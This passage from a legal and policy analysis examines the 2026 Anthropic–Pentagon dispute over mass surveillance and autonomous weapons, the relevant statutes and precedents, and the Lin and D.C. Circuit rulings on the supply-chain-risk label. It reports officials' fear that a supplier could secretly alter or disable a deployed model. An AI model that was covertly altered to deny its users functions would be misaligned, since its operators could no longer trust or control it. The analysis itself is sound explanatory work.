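The Privacy Act of 1974 may apply here, though. It forbids federal agencies to keep records of how citizens and permanent residents exercise their First Amendment rights, for example by attending a mosque or a protest, unless another statute authorizes the record, the person agrees, or the record is for authorized law enforcement. A profile that listed someone's protests could well violate the act, but that person would have to learn of the profile before suing.

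AI lowers the cost most at this step. Without it, about 500 analysts would spend a year on the profiles, at a cost of $75 million if each is paid $150,000. Suppose instead that software condenses each person's year into 1,000 stops, or about 20,000 tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads. At $1 per million tokens, a model could read one person's year for two cents and everyone's for $20,000. These prices are only illustrative, but even at 100 times the price, the model would cost $2 million, far less than the analysts.

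The number of errors grows with the number of profiles. If the model gets something serious wrong about one resident in a hundred, the agency will hold 10,000 misleading profiles. The ACLU and CDT cite at least 12 people in the United States whom police wrongly arrested after face recognition software misidentified them. Unlike those people, a resident with a misleading profile may never learn of the mistake.

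Finally, an official uses the profiles, perhaps by asking for every government employee who attended a certain protest. Because the profiles already exist, the agency can search them for people to suspect. The Constitution forbids officials to punish employees for lawful protest, but an employee who loses a security clearance may never learn the real reason. ACLU and CDT also describe "parallel construction", in which investigators recreate their evidence from another source to hide how they first got it.

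### Whether *Chatrie* stops the purchase

The Supreme Court decided *Chatrie* after the talks between Anthropic and the department had collapsed, and the decision may have made the purchase in this example unconstitutional. Laperruque and Ringrose (2026), in *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling*, draw two questions from it: how sensitive the data are, and whether the person shared them because they wanted the company to see or use them. A year of movements is plainly sensitive, and people give a weather app their location to get a forecast. The residents in the example therefore have a good claim to protection on both questions.

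The government's main reply is that *Chatrie* concerned an order to a company, whereas a broker sells its data voluntarily. After *Carpenter*, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence had already suggested that the seller could consent to a sale on its own, at least if the person concerned was not there to object. It also suggested that intelligence work might count as a "special need" exempt from the ordinary warrant rule. Immigration and Customs Enforcement also argues that the data it buys identify phones by advertising numbers, not telephone numbers. Advertising numbers can lead back to a person too, and Laperruque and Ringrose call the argument spurious.

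Resch's *Surveillance for Sale* repeats an analogy that Laperruque used in a March interview. Police who lack a warrant pay a landlord $100 for a spare key and walk into a tenant's home. Hardly anyone would accept that the landlord's consent made the search lawful. The government could answer that landlords do not sell keys to the public, whereas any advertiser can buy location data. This difference is real, but it shows only that people have already lost some privacy to advertisers. The purpose of the Fourth Amendment is to limit those who have the power to arrest people, and advertisers do not have that power.

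*Chatrie* therefore makes Amodei's claim that bulk analysis of purchased data "isn't illegal" less certain than when he made it. It also means "any lawful use" may allow less than it did in January, although the wording is the same. But the Court did not rule on purchases, and a judge could not rule on a secret purchase until somebody discovered it. Laperruque and Ringrose note that police had obtained the warrant in *Chatrie* more than seven years earlier, and the case has now gone back to a lower court to decide whether that warrant was reasonable. Until a court rules on purchases, the department's lawyers decide what *Chatrie* means for its contracts.

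### The case that existing law is enough

Officials can point to controls besides the Constitution: FISA and its court, the manual, inspectors general, and the congressional intelligence committees. They also have some evidence that these controls work. According to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), published by the community site anoni.net, FBI searches of Section 702 data for Americans' information fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025. In 2024 Congress wrote the FBI's internal approval procedures for such searches into law.

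But the FBI made those searches under a program governed by a statute, with published search counts and a court that reviews its procedures. The purchase in the example has none of these safeguards. The figures are good evidence that rules can restrain an agency, which is a reason to write rules for purchased data.

The ACLU and CDT also distrust the word "lawful" because the executive branch often decides in secret what it covers. They cite the phone records program under the USA PATRIOT Act, which let the government demand business records "relevant" to an investigation. Officials read "relevant" to include records of nearly every domestic phone call, on the theory that a few might become useful later. After September 11, Justice Department lawyers also secretly approved warrantless wiretapping that the public could not examine for years. When people sued over surveillance, the government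 argued that they could not prove it had watched them, or that a trial would expose state secrets.

These episodes show that a promise to follow the law gives less assurance when the party making it also interprets the law and can keep that interpretation secret. A supplier is poorly placed to correct this, since Anthropic could not see how the department used its models. The episodes do not show that the department planned to profile Americans with Claude.

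### Section 702 and the bills on purchased data

Congress has argued about surveillance for most of 2026, but mainly about Section 702. In April it passed two short extensions. The House passed a three-year renewal, but the Senate declined to take it up (The Washington Times, 2026). Section 702 then lapsed on June 12. Collection has continued under the FISA court's March approval, which *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) says will last until March 17, 2027. After that, the government will generally need a separate court order for each target.

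Six days before the lapse, Senators Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley asked the administration to draft an executive order, "if necessary", authorizing surveillance to fill the gap. If a president issued one, the decision would have moved to the White House because Congress failed to agree on a renewal.

In November three senior officials asked Congress to restore the law. The leading Democrats on the intelligence committees, Representative Jim Himes and Senator Mark Warner, wanted it restored before the new Congress arrives in January. Senator Ron Wyden, who has long wanted agencies to get a warrant before searching for Americans' messages, opposed any renewal without major reforms. As of November 18, negotiators had not decided whether to include the renewal in the defense authorization act.

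Adding a warrant requirement to a renewed Section 702 would not protect the million residents, because the agency bought their records rather than collecting them under Section 702. More than 25 groups wrote to Congress on November 12 to ask for both a warrant requirement and an end to what they call the data broker loophole. The House passed a bill on such purchases, the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, in 2024, but it had not become law by July 2026, when Laperruque and Ringrose were still urging Congress to pass it.

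Anthropic's limit was narrower than some of its supporters might have wanted. The ACLU and CDT cite reporting that the company did not object to the department using Claude on information collected under FISA, which can include Americans' messages to foreign targets. Its refusal therefore mattered most for data that no surveillance statute covers.

The law on this use is mostly outdated. In 1978 and 1986 Congress decided that officials should usually have to involve a court to get sensitive communications or records, but officials can now avoid this by buying data from brokers. Apart from the Privacy Act, almost no law covers analyzing the data. The rules on purchases leave most of the decision to the officials who want the data.

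### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Autonomous weapons raise a different problem because the department itself wrote the detailed policy on them. It first issued the policy, Directive 3000.09, in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The directive covers weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator.

A drone might search a valley for enemy trucks for six hours and attack any it finds. Under the directive, the department must test the drone in realistic conditions, including against an enemy who tries to fool it. The drone must complete its attacks within the area and time the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or request instructions. The operator needs training, and the controls must be easy to understand. The commander who sends it out must follow the law of war and the rules of engagement.

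Three senior officials must also approve the drone before the department starts developing it, and three must approve it again before troops receive it. Emil Michael, as under secretary for research and engineering, is one of the first three. The directive exempts some weapons from this review, such as supervised systems that defend a ship or base against incoming missiles.

If the drone passes, it can attack trucks that no person has individually approved. The department reads the directive's phrase about human judgment as satisfied when a commander has made a sound decision about where, when and why to use the weapon. That view is reasonable for a missile that flies for two minutes but harder to justify for a drone that searches for targets for six hours.

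A statute with the same wording would be stronger, mainly because neither Hegseth nor his Barrier Removal Board could set it aside. The directive also gives no one outside the department a right to enforce it. A commander can discipline an officer who ignores it, but if the Secretary ignores it, only Congress or the president can respond.

In practice, administrations of both parties have kept the directive since 2012. Officers have their own reasons to want it, because an unreliable weapon can kill the troops using it. But Hegseth has made a point of removing obstacles to military AI, so the directive's survival under earlier secretaries is only moderately reassuring.

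### What the law of armed conflict demands

"Any lawful use" must also comply with international law, which binds the United States even where Congress is silent. Dorsey and colleagues set out three rules that matter most for autonomous weapons. Armed forces must distinguish fighters from civilians, take feasible precautions to avoid harming civilians, and refrain from attacking if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage.

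None of these rules bans a weapon for being autonomous. They do require judgments, and the main disagreement is about when somebody has to make them. In the valley, a commander might check at 8 a.m. that only enemy trucks are using the road and launch the drone, and a funeral procession might arrive by 11 a.m. If the commander's judgment at launch is enough, the attack may be lawful as long as the procession was not reasonably foreseeable. Dorsey and colleagues think compliance becomes extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, if no human weighs the circumstances when the weapon fires.

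Armies have long used weapons that strike after the last human decision, such as homing missiles and sea mines, so the law can hardly require a new decision before every strike. But Dorsey and colleagues have the better argument where targets look like civilians. While a tank is a military object wherever it is, a man without a uniform may be a target only because of what he appears to be doing, and that can change within seconds.

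Governments that have joined Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions must review whether new weapons comply with the law. Only some do, and their reviews vary in rigor and openness. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but the department reviews its weapons under its own policy, so here too it is judging its own weapons. Dorsey and colleagues find this especially worrying because, in their view, the government was breaking international law at the time by attacking Iran.

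Outsiders have little chance of getting a court to review whether a use was lawful. In *Bin Ali Jaber v. United States* (2017), the families of two men killed by a drone strike in Yemen sued under federal statutes, but the federal appeals court in Washington dismissed the suit. The judges held that they could not second-guess the executive's decision to strike. A court-martial can try a soldier who deliberately kills civilians, but it is much less suited to a case in which the mistake came from a model and everyone followed procedure.

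The law on autonomous weapons is mainly discretionary. When Hegseth made his demand, Congress had passed no statute on whether a weapon may choose its own targets, though new bills may change this. General rules do apply, but they leave the hardest judgments to commanders and department officials. Amodei was asking for a firmer limit than any of those rules contained.

### Geneva and the European Union

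Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, under a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. Their expert group was due to meet again on March 2, 2026, three days after Trump's ban on Claude. The group was supposed to draft elements of a possible agreement in time for a review conference planned for November, without deciding whether the agreement would be binding.

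The group works by consensus, so one government can block a text that nearly all the others want. Most want to keep going, and in December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3 for a resolution on these weapons. But no treaty specifically limits them yet. Even if governments had decided in November to negotiate one, they would still have had to draft and ratify it, and the treaty would not have bound countries that refused to join.

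The European Union's AI Act does not cover AI systems used only for military or national security purposes. According to its preamble, this is because the EU's treaties leave national security to the member states and lawmakers considered international law a more suitable framework for military AI. The act does apply if police later use a system that an army developed. But the act would not have settled a European version of the dispute over Claude. For example, it bans AI systems that build face recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping pictures from the internet, but an intelligence service can use one for national security without breaking the act.

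The European Convention on Human Rights also limits European agencies, because it protects privacy even in national security cases. In *Big Brother Watch v. United Kingdom* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights found that Britain's bulk interception of communications had violated the right to privacy, partly because no independent body had authorized it. The applicants brought the case in 2013, after Edward Snowden revealed the program, so the ruling took almost eight years.

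## What the courts have said about refusal and punishment

American courts ruled on the dispute over Claude in less than seven months, but they considered how the government had treated Anthropic for refusing, not whether anyone should use AI for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. On August 27, 2026, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found nearly all the penalties unlawful. On September 25, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld one of the penalties 2–1.

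### Two statutes and two courts

Two courts ruled because Hegseth had used two statutes, and a company has to challenge each of them in a different place.

The older law is section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code, which began as part of the defense authorization act for 2011. It lets the Secretary of Defense keep a supplier out of national security systems, such as those used to collect intelligence or command troops. A company can challenge the Secretary's decision in an ordinary federal trial court, and Anthropic filed its challenge in Lin's court.

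The newer statute, section 4713 of title 41, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. It covers information technology more broadly, and the head of any agency can use it. Judge Gregory Katsas explained in the majority opinion that a company has 60 days to challenge the decision and can do so only in the D.C. Circuit. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), Hegseth's order under the 2018 act applies only to his own department's purchases, but a standard clause in federal contracts extends such orders to subcontractors.

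Anthropic filed both cases on March 9. The appeals court later said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the older law, which defines a supply chain risk more narrowly. The two rulings are therefore consistent about the statutes but conflict over the Constitution, although both courts looked at largely the same events and the same four-page memo by Emil Michael.

### When a restriction counts as a risk

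Under the older law, a supply chain risk is the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it. Lin read this as a law about covert attacks. The department had read it the same way in its 2012 instructions, which describe the danger as sabotage or subversion by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". A supplier that openly insists on a contract term is doing nothing covert. Lin wrote that the limits Congress had put on the Secretary's discretion would be meaningless if he could apply the label to any company he found too arrogant or difficult to trust.

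The 2018 act refers to "any person" rather than an adversary. It covers the risk that such a person may sabotage a product, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" the product so as to "deny" its function, among other effects. Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that manipulation requires no bad motive. The majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but said that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". On this reading, Anthropic meets the definition because it trains Claude to decline some tasks.

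Judge Karen Henderson dissented. Bot Mutiny reports that she thought the words around "manipulate", such as "sabotage", limit it to intentionally subversive and deceptive acts. She concluded that Congress had not meant the law to reach "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse summarizes her as arguing that Anthropic did fall within the definition, but this is almost certainly a slip for "did not", since it would mean she agreed with the majority on the main point.

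The statute's wording partly supports each side. Congress replaced "adversary" with "any person" and put "maliciously" before only one of the verbs, which suggests that the others do not require malice. But "otherwise" usually introduces something similar to what comes before it, and announcing in advance what a product will not do is not similar to sabotage.

Henderson's reading looks better because the majority's would also cover ordinary suppliers. A drone maker that programs its aircraft not to fly near airports denies the buyer a function, and so does OpenAI, which kept "full discretion" over the safety filters on the models it supplies to the department. If both count as supply chain risks, the definition no longer separates dangerous suppliers from ordinary ones, and the Secretary can decide which suppliers to exclude.

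The majority could answer that the act has other limits, since the Secretary must also find that an exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. Those limits did little to restrict Hegseth in this case, though. The court accepted that he could make "a clean break" instead of spending time and money finding out how each contractor used Claude.

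The two limits that started the dispute were only contract terms, so Katsas had to find the risk in Claude's training and in the new versions the department would need. A company with strong views could plausibly build those views into its next model. But Lin thought the department already had a remedy, because it decides when to deploy each version.

### Speech or refusal

The First Amendment bars officials from punishing people for what they say. To win a retaliation claim, a company must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government can still win by proving that it would have done the same anyway.

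The government argued that it would have found the same supply chain risk if Anthropic had refused the government's terms without saying so publicly. Lin did not believe this, because Anthropic's restrictions had been in place for about two years and she found no mention of such a risk in the record until the disagreement reached the press. Trump and Hegseth announced the penalties one day after Amodei's public statement, and Hegseth attacked the company's "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric" in his post.

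The D.C. Circuit agreed that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety but found that the advocacy had not caused the exclusion. In its view, the department acted because Anthropic would not accept "a contract term that the Department deemed essential".

The order of events gives the majority some support. Hegseth made his threat on February 24, two days before Amodei's statement, and he demanded that Anthropic accept "all lawful uses", not that it stop talking. Lin answered by citing the government's statement in its own briefs that Anthropic might secretly alter a model regardless of what its contract allowed. She took this as a concession that signing would not have protected the company. That reads a lot into the statement, because officials would have had less reason to distrust Anthropic if it had accepted their terms.

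Both motives were probably present. The refusal explains why the department wanted Claude out of its own systems, but not why housing regulators had to stop using it or why Hegseth told defense contractors to end even their unrelated dealings with Anthropic. The officials' anger at the company's public stance explains both. The courts also reviewed different actions, since the D.C. Circuit considered only the department's own exclusion of Claude, while Lin considered that kind of exclusion together with the two social media posts.

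The government has more freedom when it acts as a customer than when it makes rules for everyone. In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), a case about a trash hauler who had criticized the county that hired him, the Supreme Court told judges to weigh a contractor's speech against the government's interest in running its operations. Lin held that officials had gone well beyond ending a contract, so this more lenient test did not apply to Anthropic, and that they would have failed it anyway. The government's lawyer conceded at the hearing that the test covers only decisions to keep or end a contractual relationship.

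That concession offers a workable line between declining to buy from a company and punishing it. The department is acting as a buyer when it tells a contractor to keep Claude out of the software the contractor delivers, but it is punishing Anthropic when it tells the same contractor not to use Claude for its own payroll.

The designation under the 2018 act falls on both sides of this line. Legally, it covers only what the department buys, directly or through contractors. But it also labels the company a danger to national security, which other customers notice. Before any court ruled, more than a hundred business customers had contacted Anthropic about the government's actions, and one partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year had switched to a competitor's model for its work for the Food and Drug Administration.

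*Umbehr* also limits what a government buyer may do with its own contracts. A county can drop a hauler who charges too much, but it generally can't drop one because he complained about it at a public meeting. Lin asked the government's lawyer whether officials would violate the First Amendment if they ended a contract solely to stop criticism of the president. The lawyer was reluctant to say yes, though Lin thought the Supreme Court had settled the point long ago.

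Neither ruling creates a right to refuse the government's terms without consequences. Lin protected what Anthropic said about its limits, so a company that refused quietly would have a weaker claim under her reasoning and probably none under the majority's. It would have to rely on the wording of the statutes, and the majority's reading of the 2018 act would give it little help.

### Notice and haste

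The Fifth Amendment requires due process, which usually means officials must warn a company and hear its side before they take away something it has a right to. Lin found that the government had deprived Anthropic of such a right by damaging its reputation and barring it from competing for federal work. She also thought a hearing would have mattered, because Anthropic could easily have corrected Michael's belief that it could disable Claude during an operation.

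Lin relied heavily on *Hesai Technology v. Department of Defense*, which the D.C. Circuit had decided nine days earlier. The department had labeled Hesai a "Chinese military company", and the court held that before applying such a label, officials must disclose the unclassified evidence and let the company respond, unless there is a particular need for urgency.

In Anthropic's case, the D.C. Circuit held that the need to move quickly justified acting before hearing from the company. The 2018 act normally requires notice first but allows an agency to delay it for "an urgent national security interest". The department sent Anthropic its supporting materials on March 19, Anthropic responded, and on June 3 Hegseth refused to reconsider. The court said that because the company had "already mounted a failed challenge", it could no longer show that the lack of an earlier hearing had harmed it.

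This is the least convincing part of the majority's ruling. Hegseth ended his February 27 post with "This decision is final", so his refusal to change his mind in June is weak evidence of what he would have done if someone had explained the technology to him before he committed himself in public. He also ordered Anthropic to keep supplying Claude for up to six months, which is hard to reconcile with an emergency too urgent to allow a few days for a reply.

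A better argument for the majority is that its reading of the statute did not depend on Anthropic being able to reach a deployed model, so correcting Michael's mistake would not have changed the legal result. But a hearing also gives an official a chance to decide not to use a power he has.

Lin also found faults in how the department made its decision under the older law. The department's regulations assign the risk assessment to the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael, the department's negotiator, wrote it instead. He said a 2025 reorganization had moved such work to his office, but nobody had changed the regulation. His memo was ready one business day after Hegseth publicly ordered the designation. The government cited a Supreme Court case in which an official had also started with a preferred outcome, but the agency in that case had taken six weeks to reconsider. Lin concluded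 that the designation was "arbitrary and capricious", the legal term for a decision without a genuine and reasoned basis.

She also noted that by April, according to news reports, the NSA and NASA had started using Anthropic's Mythos model, and White House officials were discussing further collaboration. The government offered no evidence to explain why it would want to work with a company it considered a potential saboteur.

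### Who bears the doubt

Both courts said that judges should defer to the executive on national security, but they differed over what to do when nobody can be sure how a model will behave.

Lin required a specific reason to fear sabotage by Anthropic. In her view, a general worry about unpredictable models could not justify singling out one supplier. In the D.C. Circuit, uncertainty about the models helped the department. "This is a fundamental black box," Rao said at the May hearing. According to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, she and Katsas, both appointed by Trump, also suggested that the government's distrust of the supplier could help justify the decision. Henderson, appointed by an earlier Republican president, sharply criticized Hegseth at the same hearing.

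In April the court refused to suspend the designation. It weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of judges managing how the department gets AI during a war. In September it upheld the designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary of the opinion, one reason was that balancing the risks of new technology was the Secretary's responsibility.

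It is reasonable for courts to defer to the government on which model soldiers should use, because a judge cannot test Claude and a mistake could kill people. Deference is less reasonable on whether the government may officially call a company a security risk, because a mistake harms the company and not the official who made it. The 2018 act combines the two questions in one decision, so a court that defers on the first will find it hard not to defer on the second.

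### What the government may still do

The two rulings together allow some of the steps officials took or threatened against Anthropic and forbid others.

| **Step** | **Where the rulings leave it** |
|---|---|
| **Ending the department's contracts and buying another model** | Lawful under ordinary procurement rules, as Anthropic accepts |
| **Keeping Claude out of the department's systems and its contractors' work for it, under the 2018 act** | The D.C. Circuit upheld it; Anthropic has asked for a rehearing |
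| **The designation under the older law** | Lin set it aside |
| **Trump's order that every agency stop using Claude** | Lin ruled for an injunction against agencies that carry it out |
| **Hegseth's ban on all business between defense contractors and Anthropic** | Lin found it unlawful, and the government did not defend it |
| **Compelling Anthropic to supply Claude under the Defense Production Act** | Hegseth only threatened this, and neither court ruled on it |

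Anthropic can therefore sell to civilian agencies, and a defense contractor can use Claude in work unrelated to the department. The company remains shut out of the department itself despite winning under the older law, because the 2018 act covers most of the same systems and some others.

Nearly everyone agrees on the first row. Lin wrote that the department is "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice", and her earlier injunction had said that it did not have to use Claude. Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, points out that the department invoked a rarely used statute instead of winding down the relationship through ordinary procurement. The government said that simply not renewing Anthropic's contracts would leave Claude inside other suppliers' products. Lin replied that the ordinary rules on barring a contractor also restrict subcontracts above $45,000. But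 those rules exempt off-the-shelf products, and the commercial version of Claude is arguably one. The ordinary rules may therefore have left the department with a real problem, though Michael's memo did not mention it.

Anthropic lost one claim before Lin, which may matter in later disputes. It argued that Trump had violated the separation of powers because neither the Constitution nor any statute let him order every agency to drop one company. Lawfare had made a similar point before the rulings, noting that a government-wide ban would have required separate orders from the Secretary of Homeland Security and the Director of National Intelligence, with 30 days' notice to the company. It found "no apparent statutory basis" for what Trump did.

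Lin ruled for the government on this claim. Under Supreme Court precedent, an accusation that a president exceeded a statute is not in itself a constitutional claim, and she thought Anthropic's brief references to procurement law and Congress's control of spending did not show that he had clearly exceeded his constitutional authority. She ruled against his order on other grounds, because he had issued it to punish speech and Anthropic had received no hearing. Anthropic won partly because officials explained their reasons so openly, with the president calling its staff "Leftwing nut jobs". A president who gave notice and avoided such remarks might be able to order the same ban.

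Lin's ruling had some support on the right. *Anthropic’s Win Exposes the Dangers of Hollow National Security Claims* (Calvert, 2026), written for the free-market American Enterprise Institute, treats the case as a warning against hostile posts by officials and flimsy allegations of security threats. Even Thayer, who thinks Lin gave too little weight to the department's operational worries, agrees with her that national security "cannot become a phrase that ends judicial review".

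### The request for a rehearing

On October 13 Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case en banc, meaning before all its active judges. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues in its petition that the majority gave the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility or bad motive, that Hegseth skipped the notice Congress required, and that the ruling conflicts with Lin's ruling and the circuit's own precedents. *Hesai* is an obvious candidate, since a panel of the same court had insisted on notice only weeks earlier.

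The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that had supported Anthropic in court, objects in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the September ruling widens what can count as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of their position. Former CIA director Leon Panetta, former national security officials and a group of Catholic theologians also supported the petition, according to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*.

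Two articles on the legal site Lawfare consider Anthropic's chances. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary at key points, when Congress's own words suggest that it wrote the 2018 act for different threats. This argument helps Anthropic most with judges who consider a statute's history. Other judges will say that Congress voted on the words "any person" and "manipulate", whatever its members had in mind.

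Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, finds three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit reversed rulings for the executive, and thinks a rehearing is likely. Three cases are a small sample, and the court grants very few rehearings. But it sometimes grants one in circumstances like these, with a divided panel, a broad reading of a little-used law and a recent decision that points the other way. The petition was still pending in mid-November. Granting it would ordinarily cancel the panel's judgment, but the designation would stay in force unless the judges also suspended it.

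In April, the government appealed Lin's temporary injunction to the Ninth Circuit. Both parties then asked that court to wait for the D.C. Circuit. Lin's August order has since replaced the injunction, so the government would have to appeal that order to undo her ruling. If the Ninth Circuit upheld Lin on free speech while the D.C. Circuit stood by its panel's decision, two appeals courts would disagree about whether officials had punished Anthropic for speaking, and the Supreme Court would have a good reason to take the case.

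### Why neither ruling limits what AI may do

Judges decide the claims brought to them, and Anthropic's claims were about its own treatment. It did not ask either court to forbid mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, and it probably could not have done so, because it was not the target of those uses. The people who might be targets were not parties to the case. The ACLU and CDT wrote about those people's interests in a supporting brief, but it could not add a claim to the case.

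Granting Anthropic everything it has asked for would not stop the department from running purchased location data through another company's model. A new statute could forbid that use for every supplier, including Anthropic, even if the designation survives every appeal.

The rulings make it riskier for a supplier to refuse. According to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, Anthropic told the court that the September decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. A company like Google could absorb the loss of its military business, but a small developer that earns most of its revenue through defense contractors could not. Under the majority's reading, such a developer could lose all of that work over a restriction that it disclosed honestly and built into its model. It will probably accept "any lawful use" without a public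 argument, so Congress and the courts may never learn of its objections.
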